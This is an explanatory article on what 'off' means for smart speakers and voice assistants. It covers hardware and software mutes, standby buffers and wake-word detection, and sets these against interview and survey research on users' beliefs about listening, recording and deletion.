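# What users believe "off" means for AI systems that sense in the background

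## The different states a listening or watching device can be in

Many household and wearable devices have microphones or cameras that work before anyone gives a command. The most familiar is the smart speaker, an internet-connected loudspeaker with microphones and a voice assistant, which is software that responds to spoken requests. Amazon sells Echo speakers with Alexa, Google has built speakers around Google Assistant, and Apple puts Siri in its phones and watches. People usually call these assistants with a wake word, a spoken phrase such as "Alexa" that the device listens for continuously. Calling the assistant by saying the wake word, pressing a button or tapping a screen is an activation. Whatever a microphone, camera or screen reader senses without such a command is passive perception, which a device needs in order to detect its wake word.

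The word "off" comes from simpler machines. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington research group, classes older recording devices as either on or off in its infographic *Understanding Uses of Audio Sensors in Connected Devices* (2017), but it labels voice assistants "always ready" because they transmit nothing until they detect a wake phrase. Specialists disagree on how to describe this state. Gray's *Always On* (2016) argues that a waiting device is not really "listening", since it uses its microphone as one more environmental sensor, much as a phone uses its compass. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, says in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) that an assistant on standby is "constantly listening". Both are describing a device that analyses a few seconds of sound locally and sends none of it. Since experts disagree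 over whether this is listening, it is not surprising that "off" means different things to different owners.

### From no power to stored data

An unplugged speaker senses nothing, holds no sound in memory and sends nothing. Unplugging it does not delete recordings that the company already stores from earlier requests. Do, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security*, observe that many owners unplug their speakers for reassurance, because a mute button, even one that works, does not show how it prevents capture. Chandrasekaran, Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Blackout and Obfuscator*, took a remote-controlled socket into 24 households and noted that it gives privacy immediately, but that the speaker needs a long reboot when power returns.

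A hardware cut-off physically breaks the sensor's power or signal while the device keeps running. The microphone button on an Echo works this way. According to Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018), a white paper for business customers, the button electrically disconnects the microphones, and the circuit can power either the microphones or a red light, but not both. Neither software nor a voice command can reverse this, and the microphones stay off after a power cut. Recent MacBooks have a cut-off that needs no button. According to Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect*, closing the lid trips a sensor, and fixed circuitry disables the microphone within half a second. No program on the machine can override this, whatever its privileges. The camera stays connected because the lid covers it.

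When the microphone is cut off, the device has no new sound from it to hold, send or store, but the rest of the product still works. According to Amazon's *Turn Your Echo Device’s Microphones On or Off*, an Echo in this state still responds to the Alexa app and still takes voice commands through the app or Amazon's voice remote.

A software mute relies on program code and leaves the microphone able to capture sound. Amazon's wireless earphones, Echo Buds, are an example. According to the company's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* for UK customers, the microphones stay powered when the Buds are muted, because noise reduction and the pass-through of outside sound depend on them. They turn off only in the charging case. Sound therefore still enters the muted device and may pass through its memory, and the owner relies on code to keep it from the assistant.

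One product can have both kinds of "off". *AVS UX for Product Buttons*, Amazon's design rules for Alexa products, requires a hardware control that removes power from all microphones and cameras. It also permits a separate "Hands Free" control that disables only wake-word detection. Google similarly distinguishes the microphone switch on a speaker from the setting that turns off "Hey Google". Users who turn off "Hey Google" can still activate the assistant in other ways.

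A device on standby has power and is sensing, but nobody has activated it. Its microphone runs, and it keeps a rolling buffer, a short stretch of recent sensor data in memory that newer data constantly overwrites. The EDPB puts the buffer's length at a few seconds. Amazon states that an Echo on standby keeps the buffer only in temporary memory and sends no audio to the company.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, checked some of the manufacturer's claims about its own product by taking full control of a first-generation Echo and decrypting its traffic. The speaker sent out microphone audio only while its indicator was on. An indicator is a light, sound or icon that tells people a sensor is in use. This result covers one model with software from October 2019. The researchers found the same pattern in the network traffic of the other assistants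 they examined, except for a speaker from the Chinese manufacturer Xiaomi. With its light off, that speaker seemed to upload speech that merely resembled its wake word.

A waiting device may also sense things other than speech. Some Echo speakers emit ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear, and use their microphones to detect movement in the room. The UK FAQ says this starts only after the owner turns on a motion feature, but Amazon's *What Is Presence Detection?* allows for features that are on by default. One such feature, described in Amazon's *Turn Presence Detection Off or On with Your Echo Show 8*, adapts what the screen shows on the company's 2025 smart displays. The processing happens on the device, but Amazon says an Echo sends a signal to the cloud (the company's remote computers) when it detects motion. Echo displays with cameras also send data about events, such as a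 person coming near or facing the screen. Google also uses ultrasound, but its *Turn on Ultrasound sensing* promises that no presence data leaves the device. An Echo on standby can therefore send Amazon a signal that someone has entered the room, even if it sends no audio.

After activation, the device records and transmits. An Echo lights up blue and streams audio to the cloud, starting a fraction of a second before the wake word and ending when software there determines that the request is over. The microphones favour the voice of the person speaking, but the recording can still include a bystander, a person within range who neither owns nor controls the device. The session can also continue after the first request. According to Amazon's US privacy FAQ, *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, joining Alexa+, a newer version of the assistant, turns on Follow Up Mode on compatible devices.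 In this mode, users can make further requests without repeating the wake word, and a visual indicator shows when the mode is available.

The last state, data kept after the session ends, concerns the company's servers more than the device. Amazon's US customers can set recordings and transcripts to be deleted automatically after 3 or 18 months. They can also choose not to save recordings, in which case Amazon deletes the audio after processing but keeps the transcript for 30 days. Even after deletion, records of what Alexa did in response may remain, as may systems that Amazon has already trained on the data. None of this depends on what the speaker is doing now, so Amazon can still have 18 months of requests on file after an owner unplugs an Echo.

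### How a device detects its wake word

Apple has published an unusually detailed account of how an iPhone detects "Hey Siri". The microphone turns sound into 16,000 numbers a second. Software divides that stream into frames of about a hundredth of a second, each describing the frequencies present, and feeds about twenty frames at a time, or a fifth of a second of sound, to a small neural network. The network estimates how likely the sound is to belong to each of about twenty classes, which are the successive pieces of "Hey Siri", silence, and all other speech.

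A fifth of a second is too short to contain the phrase, so a further calculation accumulates the evidence. For piece *i* of the phrase at time *t*, the running score is

F(i, t) = max{ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) } + q(i, t)

where q(i, t) is the network's score for that piece at that instant. The two terms inside the brackets stand for the two things a speaker can be doing: still pronouncing the same piece, with an adjustment s(i), or moving on from the piece before, with an adjustment m(i−1). The formula keeps whichever fits better. The score for the final piece comes out high only if the right sounds arrived in the right order and at a plausible pace.

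The device then compares that score with a threshold. On the iPhone, a low-power processor runs the small network all day, and a score above the threshold wakes the main processor, which repeats the test with a larger network. The first-generation Echo had one processor for the job, and Schönherr and colleagues found that wake-word detection took up about half of that processor's time. The Echo's scores ran from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.57 counted as the wake word. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 was a near miss, for which the light stayed dark and no audio left the device.

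Once a score passes the threshold, the Echo's light comes on and it starts uploading audio, including roughly half a second from before the wake word. A more powerful recogniser in the cloud checks again for the wake word and, if it doesn't detect one, signals the Echo to stop. This takes one or two seconds, and by then at least that much audio has gone to Amazon. If the cloud recogniser also detects a wake word by mistake, the upload can easily reach ten seconds or more. Apple's servers run a similar check for Siri and return the phone to sleep if the person said something else, such as "Hey Seriously".

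No threshold gets every case right, because scores for the wake word and for similar sounds overlap. A mumbled "Alexa" from across a noisy room can score lower than a clearly spoken "Alex" beside the device. Lowering the threshold helps the device catch more people who are calling it, but also causes more misactivations, in which it activates although nobody addressed it.

The Echo's wake-word threshold dropped from 0.57 to 0.43 while the speaker played music or carried a call, presumably because a voice is harder to pick out then. A stray remark that scored 0.50 would therefore have started an upload while the radio was playing through the speaker, but not when the speaker was silent. After a near miss, the iPhone becomes more sensitive for a few seconds in case the user is about to repeat the phrase. Google lets owners adjust how readily a speaker responds to "Hey Google".

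The EDPB reports that developers tend to set a fairly low activation threshold on the device and leave the stricter test to the server. Manufacturers have a reason to do this, because people notice at once when a speaker doesn't respond. The arrangement is convenient for users but weakens their privacy, since the sound has left the house before the stricter test happens.

### Three questions inside one

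A mental model is what a person believes, rightly or wrongly, about how a system behaves. Do and colleagues take a closely related idea, the "conceptual model", from the design theorist Don Norman, and argue that privacy controls seldom help people form a good one. For example, someone who changes an app's microphone permission on a phone sees little sign of what has changed or how.

A product's consent moment is the point at which it treats the user as having agreed to data capture. For a smart speaker, that point is activation. But the upload includes half a second of audio from before the wake word, and so from before the user is taken to have agreed. A misactivation is worse, because the speaker acts as if someone had agreed when nobody had spoken to it. Barrett and Liccardi's *Accidental Wiretaps* treats such recordings as a privacy law problem in their own right, and the EDPB thought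 it highly unlikely that an accidental activation could count as valid consent. A guest whose voice is recorded as part of the host's request has not said the wake word either.

Someone who asks whether a speaker is off may want to know whether it is sensing, whether it is recording, or whether anyone else is receiving what it picks up. In standby, the speaker is sensing, but it is recording only in the limited sense that a buffer holds the last few seconds of audio, and nobody else is receiving that audio.

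Companies' own explanations do not always distinguish between these states. Google's help page answers the question of whether its assistant is listening all the time by saying that on standby it sends nothing people say to Google's servers. That answer covers what Google receives, and the page addresses sensing only further down, where it explains that a device on standby processes short snippets of audio. Amazon's US FAQ asks whether Alexa is recording all of a customer's conversations and answers "No". This is a fair answer to that question, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that the microphones are idle.

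A 2025 change to Alexa involved the same distinction, between sending audio and saving it. Some Echo owners had used a setting named "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which processed their commands on the device. *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) reported that Amazon had confirmed the option would end on 28 March 2025 and all recordings would go to its data centres. Owners who took no action were moved to "Don't save recordings", according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*. Under that setting, Amazon receives the audio, processes it and then deletes it. The two labels sound alike, and the change made little difference to owners who cared mainly about storage, but it removed the protection for those who wanted their audio to stay at home.

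### One kitchen conversation in each state

The table describes two people talking for two minutes beside a smart speaker with no camera or motion sensing. In most rows, they never address the speaker. In the row for capture after activation, one of them says "Alexa, set a timer for ten minutes" halfway through, and the last row covers what happens to that request afterwards. An extra row shows a misactivation that the cloud check rejects. The durations and storage periods are for the Echo and come from Amazon and from Schönherr and colleagues.

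| State of the speaker | Sensed | Held in the speaker | Sent to the company | Stored afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No power | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing new |
| Hardware cut-off | No sound | No sound | No sound | Nothing new |
| Software mute | Potentially all two minutes | Depends on the code; perhaps a short buffer for other functions | No audio for the assistant, if the code works as described | Nothing new, on the same condition |
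| Standby | All two minutes | The latest few seconds | No audio | No audio |
| Standby, with a misactivation that the cloud rejects | All two minutes | The latest few seconds | One or two seconds, including some talk from before the supposed wake word | Possibly a short clip in the owner's voice history |
| Capture after activation | All two minutes | The latest few seconds, plus audio on its way out | Half a second of talk, the timer request, and anything the other person says over it | Depends on the owner's settings |
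| Data kept after the session | Depends on the speaker's present state | Depends on the speaker's present state | Nothing further from that session | Recording and transcript until deletion, which can be automatic after 3 or 18 months; with saving off, the transcript alone for 30 days |

### Hearing nothing, recording everything

An idle speaker still listens through its microphone, because it has to hear its own name to respond. The standby row can suggest otherwise, since the light is dark, no audio is leaving the device, and the company says that it is not recording. Someone who believes that an idle speaker hears nothing has no reason to press the microphone button before a private conversation or to check the voice history for accidental recordings. A misactivation will also seem inexplicable to them, because they think the microphone was off.

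Other users believe the opposite, that because the microphone is live, the company must have the whole two minutes. On the Echo that Schönherr and colleagues opened up, conversation that did not trigger the detector disappeared from the buffer within seconds, so the company did not have it. Someone who assumes otherwise may unplug a speaker when its button would have been enough, or decide that the settings do nothing and leave them unchanged. Do and colleagues cite a similar, widely held belief that advertisers eavesdrop through phone microphones to choose their adverts, and they link such distrust to the money companies make from personal data. Switching off an app's microphone permission does little to ease the suspicion, because the user still cannot see that listening has become impossible.

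## What people say about "off" in interviews and diaries

Interviews and diaries show why people come to believe that an idle speaker hears nothing, or that it records everything. Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018), in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, studied 17 people who used smart speakers and 17 who had considered buying one but decided against it. For a week in July 2017, the users filled in an online diary at least once a day about when they had used the speaker, when they had thought of using it but had not, and when it had activated by accident. An interviewer then visited each user at home and asked how they thought the speaker worked, asking directly about privacy only if they had not already raised it. The recruitment posters did not mention privacy, to avoid attracting mainly people who worried about it.

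The diaries contained no sign of anyone protecting their privacy around the speaker. Six users reported misactivations and found them funny. Of the 17 people interviewed, 11 knew that their speaker had a mute button, but only two used it, one of them to stop a child from playing with the speaker too much.

These counts describe 17 people living around the University of Michigan, 11 of whom saw themselves as early adopters of new technology, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of all owners press mute. Interview studies are meant to find the range of beliefs and the reasons behind them, and researchers often keep recruiting until interviews stop producing new ideas. Abdi, Ramokapane and Such (2019), in *More than Smart Speakers*, reached that point after nine or ten of their 17 interviews with users in the UK. Cheng and Ramokapane (2025), in *Erasing the Echo*, reached it after 13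 of 20, and they warn against treating their counts as estimates for a wider population. A belief that only one participant voiced may be common among owners who never respond to study advertisements, and a survey is needed to find out.

### Why the mute button goes unused

Three of the Michigan users had never noticed the button, and another three knew it existed but not how it worked. Two people who came across it during the interview assumed it would silence the speaker, as the mute button on a television remote does. One of them said, "I always think that's turn the speaker off, not turn the listening off." A few thought voice commands such as "Alexa, mute yourself" would have the same result.

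Four users objected that muting defeats the purpose of a hands-free device. Muting an Echo for one conversation means walking over to press the button, then going back to press it again before the speaker will respond to its wake word. That is a lot of effort for people who bought the speaker to use when their hands are full, such as to set a timer while holding a baby.

Distrust was another reason. Both of the users who pressed the button doubted that it stopped the recording, and one pointed out that the only evidence was that the speaker no longer responded. This objection is reasonable, since a speaker that stopped answering but kept recording would seem the same from across the room. Amazon says the red light on an Echo rules this out, but the light reassures only owners who know how the circuit works.

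When the interviewer asked how they would stop the speaker from listening, nine users thought of unplugging it before they thought of the button. One considered unplugging safer "because I understand how electricity works", but did not understand how the button worked. Schönherr and colleagues later wrote that most participants preferred unplugging. But the nine were predicting what they would do, and no one had reported unplugging the speaker during a week of keeping diaries.

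Chandrasekaran, Banerjee and colleagues (2021) found that add-on devices that cut a speaker's power or disable recording at its microphones involve complex trade-offs between usefulness, privacy and ease of use. The finding comes from *PowerCut and Obfuscator*, the final version of their 24-household study.

Some owners do mute their speakers. In a focus group of four Echo owners for *Making Privacy Graspable* (2019), one regularly pressed the mute button before bed and another mentioned using it when talking about sensitive matters. Lau and colleagues also cite research on people with disabilities in which two participants turned off the microphone during sensitive conversations and a third unplugged the speaker.

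In *Unplug, Mute, Avoid*, Alorini, Wu and colleagues (2025) found both habits among 16 users in Riyadh and Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Each participant first spent a week working through a kit at home, which contained a diary, a map for marking the speaker and any places where privacy felt at risk, and a set of situations to respond to. The researchers then held interviews in August and September 2024. One participant kept the speaker muted whenever it was not in use. Another muted it to keep something private, or unplugged it "to make sure that it will not work".

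One situation in the kit was a speaker that activates during a private conversation and seems to record it. One participant would stop talking, check the settings and delete the history, while another would unplug the speaker and warn everyone else in the room. A third had already experienced this and paused the conversation until the speaker was off. The Michigan users had laughed at their misactivations. The seven years between the studies and the difference in culture may explain part of the contrast, but so may the method. Lau and colleagues avoided raising privacy for as long as they could, whereas the Saudi participants had spent a week marking privacy risks on a map of their home, which probably brought more precautions to mind.

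### Four meanings of "off"

These habits reflect different ideas of what a speaker has stopped doing when it is "off". People use the word both for a speaker on standby and for one they have muted. The table compares four of these ideas with how an Echo works, based on Amazon's documents and the Echo that Schönherr and colleagues opened up.

| What "off" means to the person | When this is true of an Echo | What the person tends to do |
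|---|---|---|
| It is deaf | When it has no power, or after someone presses the microphone button | Nothing, if they believe this of a speaker on standby; press mute, if they believe it of the button |
| It hears but does not record | On standby too, apart from the few seconds in the rolling buffer and any misactivations | Leave the speaker on, and open the voice history mostly out of curiosity |
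| It sends nothing out of the house | On standby too, as far as audio goes and apart from misactivations | Leave the speaker on, or disconnect it from the internet |
| Nobody can be sure what it is doing | The doubt is unfounded for the microphone button, if Amazon describes the circuit correctly, but an owner cannot check this by looking | Unplug the speaker, move it, watch what they say near it, or never buy one |

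People who think a speaker picks up no sound while it waits may never mention it, because they see nothing to discuss. One Michigan user said they had never connected smart speakers with privacy until the interview. They had bought the speaker on impulse and did not know that it kept a voice history. Yet when asked about continuous recording, they argued that finding anything relevant in so much audio would take too much computing power. In making that argument, the user accepted that the speaker can pick up sound, but they may well have thought of it only during the interview. Interviews can prompt beliefs as well as record them, and it is hard to tell afterwards which has happened.

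Believing that a muted speaker can't pick up sound is more useful, because it gives people a reason to press the mute button. The Saudi participant who mutes an Alexa speaker between uses is acting on this belief, which is correct for an Echo. The two Michigan users who thought mute controlled the volume were worse off, because they had a working way to stop the speaker from picking up their speech but would not have thought to use the button for that.

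Many of the people Lau and colleagues interviewed accepted that the speaker could hear them but thought it recorded only their commands. They were often vague about the difference. One non-user thought the speaker could record anything said in the room but added, "I don't think it's intelligent enough to remember." The most common argument was that storing everything every speaker heard would take an "astronomical" amount of data, and searching it would take an equally excessive amount of computing. One user Abdi and colleagues interviewed believed that the company stored nothing, not even requests, because there would be too much data.

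The cost argument is weak. Software can compress speech to about 16 kilobits a second, so a full day of sound from one home takes up less than 200 megabytes. Recording every home all the time would still be a big undertaking, but Lau and colleagues point out that a company could feasibly collect everything about particular people if someone compelled it to. The users were roughly right about standby, but the cost of recording everyone would not protect any one of them.

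Three users had better evidence, because they had looked at their voice history and found only their own commands. A non-user said that seeing such a list would not settle the matter. The history shows what the company has chosen to list, so it cannot prove that nothing is missing, but it does let an owner find recordings of misactivations. Few of the Michigan users treated it as a privacy tool. Eleven opened it to see what they had said or to look for funny exchanges, and only one had deleted anything.

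Several users also argued that even if the speaker did record everything, nobody would find their lives interesting. Lau and colleagues take the need for both arguments as a sign that these users were not entirely comfortable with the bargain they had made.

Abdi and colleagues found a different misunderstanding, about where requests are processed. They asked people to describe, step by step, what a speaker does with an everyday request such as a weather update. Ten of the 13 who used it for such requests thought the speaker processed them itself, and one compared it to a small brain. About half of all 17 participants thought the speaker also stored their data. Others thought the data was stored in the company's cloud, or in both places, and none knew how long the company kept it. Five of the six who controlled lights or other devices by voice thought the speaker communicated with them directly,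 without involving any company's servers.

Someone who believes this has little reason to fear a misactivation, since they think even deliberate requests stay in the house. Unplugging the speaker or throwing it away would also seem to get rid of the recordings, although the company still has them.

All 17 of these users worried about unwanted listening, even though they thought the speaker kept everything on the device. They mostly worried about hackers, government agencies and advertisers, and seldom about the company that already received their requests. Some switched the speaker off when they were asleep or having a private conversation. They also switched it off when they went out, so that nobody else could use it. Others felt there was nothing they could do. One had antivirus software on a computer and a phone but did not know how to protect a speaker. The interviews took place shortly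 before news reports that people were analysing Alexa recordings, and Abdi and colleagues accept that the reports might have changed what users believed about the company.

One participant in Saudi Arabia turned the speaker off and also disconnected it from the internet. Disconnecting a speaker makes sense to someone who worries about audio leaving the house, but it wouldn't help someone who objects to the microphone being live. A person who thinks only about whether the speaker is "on" might not see the difference.

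People who distrust their speakers do not always unplug them. One Michigan user assumed that the company was already recording everything because it had not yet "found all the use cases", but was content to keep using the speaker. Another believed it recorded only commands but would not have minded being wrong. Convenience mattered more to both of them than what the speaker recorded, so more accurate information might have changed their beliefs about it but not how they used it.

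Eight of the 17 non-users had decided against smart speakers for privacy reasons. One suspected hidden backdoors and compared the mute button to a phone with a dark screen, which could be recording without its owner knowing. Two others trusted the companies to record only commands but thought someone might hack in and listen. A clearer promise from Amazon might reassure people who doubt the company, but it does nothing about hackers. A hardware cut-off addresses both worries for anyone who believes it works.

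People who own a speaker but distrust it can end up changing their daily habits around it. Several of the Saudi participants kept theirs in a bedroom or study so that it would not overhear the living room, although others thought the bedroom was the worst place for a microphone. Some avoided sensitive subjects when using the speaker. One of the UK users would ask it about the weather but looked up a relative's illness on a computer, so that the speaker would not store the search. Such precautions make a speaker less useful every day, and some of these people had a button that would have spared them the trouble during private conversations.

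### What people think deletion does

People's sense of safety also depends on what they think happens to old recordings, since a speaker that is off today may have recorded plenty last month. Cheng and Ramokapane interviewed 20 users of Alexa and Google speakers at the University of Bristol, then watched them try to delete voice recordings and written transcripts from a speaker in the lab and reset it to its factory settings. Participants explained their thinking as they went. Most were students, and 14 of the 20 were in their twenties or had just turned 30, so one might expect them to find the tasks easy.

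Eleven of them did not know that the companies turn their speech into text and keep it. People thought of giving the speaker reminders or playlists, and had not considered the recordings and transcripts of their requests. Among those who did think about the two formats, five saw no real difference between them, and another five considered the recordings more private because a voice also carries emotion and can identify the person talking.

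Participants disagreed about deletion much as they did about standby. Twelve believed deleted data was gone for good. Three people took the lack of a recycle bin as confirmation, reasoning that data they could not get back no longer existed. Eight thought somebody could still recover it, and one of them said Amazon's support staff had once restored a deleted music file. That file was a purchase or an upload, and companies may handle voice recordings differently. Nine participants thought employees or developers could still open data that users had deleted.

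According to Amazon, some traces of a request can remain after the recording is deleted. Users who believe that deletion removes every trace are therefore too optimistic, but this does not mean that an engineer can still play the recording.

None of the participants could check for themselves whether a deletion had worked. Sixteen wanted more information or a confirmation. Cheng and Ramokapane consider this reasonable but not sufficient, since a message on a phone does not prove that every copy is gone. Google's assistant accepts spoken requests to delete recordings by default, but Alexa users must first turn the feature on in the settings. If they haven't, an Echo may keep a recording after they tell it to delete what it just heard.

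Users may also be unsure who can access the recordings. In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026) interviewed five older adults who were getting used to voice assistants and found that they did not know who had access to their data. Anyone with the password to an Amazon account can hear the recordings saved there, including background talk and accidental activations. For an older person, that could be a grandchild or whoever set up the speaker.

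The five participants said at first that they had few worries. The researchers then went through cards with them based on their earlier interviews and device logs, which made it easier to talk about particular pieces of information and who received them. In these conversations, participants raised more specific concerns. Five people are too few to show how often this happens, but it is a reason for caution about the untroubled Michigan users. People who tell an interviewer that a speaker does not worry them may have weighed the risks and accepted them, or they may not have been able to think of any.

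### When the switch belongs to someone else

Knowing how a speaker works may be of little use to a bystander. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports online interviews, averaging 74 minutes, with 18 domestic workers in the UK. All of them regularly came across smart cameras, speakers or similar devices in their employers' homes and used such devices in their own. At work, the employer decided where a camera went and what it recorded, and the workers had little room to object. Their contracts with agencies were often too vague to help. Data about a worker could stay in an employer's system after the job ended.

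At home, the same people could choose what to buy and when to turn it off, yet they were still unsure how long the companies kept their data. Because these were the same people, a difference in technical knowledge cannot explain why they felt more exposed at work.

Guests depend on what their host tells them. One Saudi participant recalled a female visitor who was uncomfortable because a device with a camera was nearby. Another kept a speaker in a bedroom without telling the rest of the family and switched it off when someone came in. This protected visitors but gave them no say. After house sitters had stayed, a Michigan user, by contrast, checked the voice history to see what they had asked for. The user admitted this was "a little voyeuristic" but found it entertaining.

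## How many users hold which beliefs: the surveys

*Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019) is a good place to start for counts of what smart speaker owners believe. In February 2019, the researchers surveyed 116 people in the US who owned an Amazon or Google speaker and had used it at least 30 times. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, with an advertisement that did not mention privacy.

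Participants answered through a Chrome extension they installed. Because they were logged in to their Amazon or Google accounts, the extension could fetch the list of recordings the company held from their speaker. It played up to five of these, picked at random, and participants answered questions about each one before hearing the next. The researchers received the answers but never heard the audio. The median participant had 1,850 stored interactions. For about a quarter of participants, the list was so long that the extension stopped downloading it after 90 seconds, which made newer recordings more likely to be selected.

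People asked a general question about being recorded have to imagine the recordings, and will probably think of a timer or a weather request. A random sample of their own recordings also includes ones they have forgotten or never knew about. One participant wrote, "I was kind of shocked to hear my son's voice in the recording." Still, 55.2% of participants would have deleted none of their recordings and 13.8% would have deleted all of them, so the choice of recording made a difference mainly for the remaining 31%.

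The extension was most useful for counting accidental recordings, because owners cannot remember recordings they never knew about. Participants identified 1.7% of the recordings as television, music or other played audio and 2.9% as noise. In another 6.3%, someone was talking but not to the device. These add up to about 11%, or roughly 200 accidental recordings for an owner with 1,850 in their account. The share of all activations that were accidental must have been higher, because the researchers had filtered out recordings that the assistant had already marked as mistakes.

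### What owners knew about their recordings

Before speaker owners heard any recordings, Malkin and colleagues asked them what happened to the audio after a question or command. The correct answer at the time was that the company kept it indefinitely, and 48.3% chose it. Another 41.4% thought the company saved the audio temporarily, 4.3% thought it saved nothing, and 6.0% did not know. With 116 participants, the 48.3% figure would have a margin of error of about nine points even if the sample were random. The recruitment notice had also mentioned questions about "a few specific interactions" with the speaker, which may have alerted some people that the company kept a record.

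This question was about deliberate requests, so it does not measure what people believe about standby. Someone could know that Amazon keeps every request and still think the microphone is inactive between requests. The answers are relevant to misactivations, because an owner who thinks the audio disappears after each request will probably think the same of an accidental recording.

Most (56.0%) did not know that the company had a web page where they could review their recordings. Only 28 of the 116 knew that they could delete recordings there, and nine had done so. Carnegie Mellon University's *Smart speakers & privacy choices*, a student report, cites another 2019 study, by Ammari and colleagues, in which only 26.8% of users did not know that they could delete their history, yet just 11% had deleted any of it. The share who knew about deletion was therefore about a quarter in one study and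 as much as three-quarters in the other, but only around a tenth had used it in either. The samples differ too much for a firm conclusion, but telling people about deletion seems unlikely to lead many of them to use it.

### Muting, and knowing that the microphone is live

An older and smaller survey, *What's up with Privacy?* (Manikonda, Deotale and Kambhampati, 2017), comes closer to the question of what an idle speaker hears. It covered 51 science and engineering students, nearly all of whom had an Echo at home. Ten of them (19.6%) did not know that the device was always listening. About half of those ten became more concerned when the researchers told them.

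Ten of the 51 students did not know this, a striking share for a technically minded group. Forty-five were men and 49 were aged 18 to 20. The sample is too small and unusual to support an estimate for owners in general, and the survey is nine years old.

Manikonda and colleagues also asked about the microphone button and found that 47% muted the microphone, 29.4% did not, and 23.6% did not know that they could. Two years later, only 18.6% of participants in a study by Malkin and colleagues described taking any step to protect their privacy. About 5% mentioned turning off the microphone and another 4% unplugging the speaker.

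Much of this gap probably comes from the wording. Manikonda and colleagues asked about the mute function by name, and by that stage of the survey the students knew that the device was always listening. They also counted muting for any reason, including to prevent unwanted responses. Malkin and colleagues asked an open-ended question about steps to protect privacy, so someone who mutes to avoid interruptions had no reason to mention it. Some of the students may also have thought "mute" referred to the volume, a confusion that Lau and colleagues found in their interviews. The 47% is therefore best taken as a generous count of people who ever mute, and the 5% as a count of those who think of muting as a privacy measure. Neither figure measures how often people mute.

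### The belief that phones listen for advertising

Surveys about the opposite error, that an idle device records everything, mostly concern phones and advertising. In an older British poll, YouGov's *Three in five smartphone owners say it’s likely that their device is…*, 61% of smartphone owners thought it likely that their phone was listening to them without being prompted. The figure was 70% among owners of smart home devices. These numbers are hard to interpret because a smart speaker on standby does, in a sense, listen without being prompted. Both someone who understood standby and someone who thought Amazon was recording every conversation could have answered "very likely".

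Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues (2025), in *My phone must be listening!*, separated the two ideas better. In spring 2023 they surveyed 886 daily smartphone users in the US, the Netherlands and Poland. They told participants that people sometimes see an advert for something they have recently talked about offline, and asked them to explain in their own words how this worked. On a later page, participants rated how likely several explanations were, including that a device had listened to the conversation, that the advert was a coincidence, that it was based on the person's earlier searches and shopping, and that the conversation had made the advert more noticeable.

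The first column of figures below combines people who had, might have, or had not seen such an advert. In the last two columns, a higher average means participants thought the explanation more likely.

| Country | Named listening in their own words | Rated listening as likely | Average rating: a device listened | Average rating: earlier online activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43% | 72% | 4.69 | 4.98 |
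| Netherlands | 15% | 56% | 4.02 | 4.97 |
| Poland | 22% | 57% | 4.23 | 4.58 |

In the Netherlands, nearly four times as many people accepted the listening explanation when it was shown to them as had thought of it themselves. The figures in the first column are probably somewhat low, since many participants described the experience without giving a cause, often in a way that hinted at listening. Participants could also rate more than one explanation as likely, and in every country earlier online activity got a higher average rating than listening. Some of the 72% of Americans who thought listening likely may have considered ordinary tracking even more likely, so it would be wrong to report that 72% of Americans believe their phones eavesdrop on them.

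People who often noticed such adverts were more likely to attribute them to listening, as were people who scored high on a general measure of belief in conspiracies. Both correlations were modest, between 0.2 and 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match. People who considered themselves good with technology were no less likely to believe in the listening. Segijn and colleagues point out that a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether seeing the adverts produces the belief or the belief makes people notice the adverts.

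A newer survey from India has a far larger sample but a weaker question. LocalCircles' *2 in 3 citizens surveyed confirm seeing advertisements based on their private…* (2026) reports that 67% of 12,960 people had, in the past year, seen adverts for something after discussing it on the phone, up from 53% four years earlier. The title presents this as confirmation that the conversations caused the adverts, but LocalCircles, a social media platform, asked only whether the adverts came after the conversations. Someone who had also searched for the product would have answered yes. The participants were registered members of the platform who chose to respond, and people annoyed by such adverts may have been more likely to respond.

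Some of the suspicion comes from the advertising trade. The software blogger Willison rejects the theory that devices listen in to target ads, but his *6 posts tagged “microphone-ads-conspiracy”* describes a sales presentation by the American company Cox Media Group that came to light in 2024. The presentation offered advertisers a service called "Active Listening" and claimed that smart devices gather data by listening to conversations. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced that Cox and two other firms would pay nearly $1 million to settle charges that they had deceived customers about the service.

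*Are Devices Really Listening?* (2026), an Advertising Research Foundation survey of advertising professionals, found that most thought it technically possible to target adverts using offline conversations, but respondents disagreed on whether anyone does. Given this disagreement within the industry, it is unreasonable to treat every phone owner who suspects listening as badly informed.

Some people suspect the government as well as advertisers. In YouGov's *Privacy and Govt. Surveillance* (2025), 24% of US citizens thought the government was monitoring smart home devices, including their own. Another 27% thought it was monitoring only other people's, 20% said it was not, and 30% were unsure. YouGov weighted its 1,131 responses to match the adult population, so the survey is a better guide to national opinion than the smaller online samples. But "monitoring" could mean that officials obtain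 requests a company has stored, without listening live, so the 24% is not a count of people who think their speaker records all day.

### Not knowing and not caring

Owners who take no precautions may not know what a speaker does, or they may know and not mind. In Malkin and colleagues' survey, 71.7% of participants said they had never had a privacy concern about their speaker. The people who knew about deletion but had never used it were the clearest case of not minding. They agreed that they had nothing they needed to delete, and one described the family's requests as "extremely mundane".

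Other answers suggest that some owners lack information. Almost a quarter of participants said they now intended to protect their privacy because of something they had learned from the survey. When Malkin and colleagues asked about a setting that would delete recordings automatically, 77.8% said they would probably turn it on. Some people will not act on these intentions, but the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that owners simply do not care. An owner who has never heard of stored recordings can truthfully report no concerns about them.

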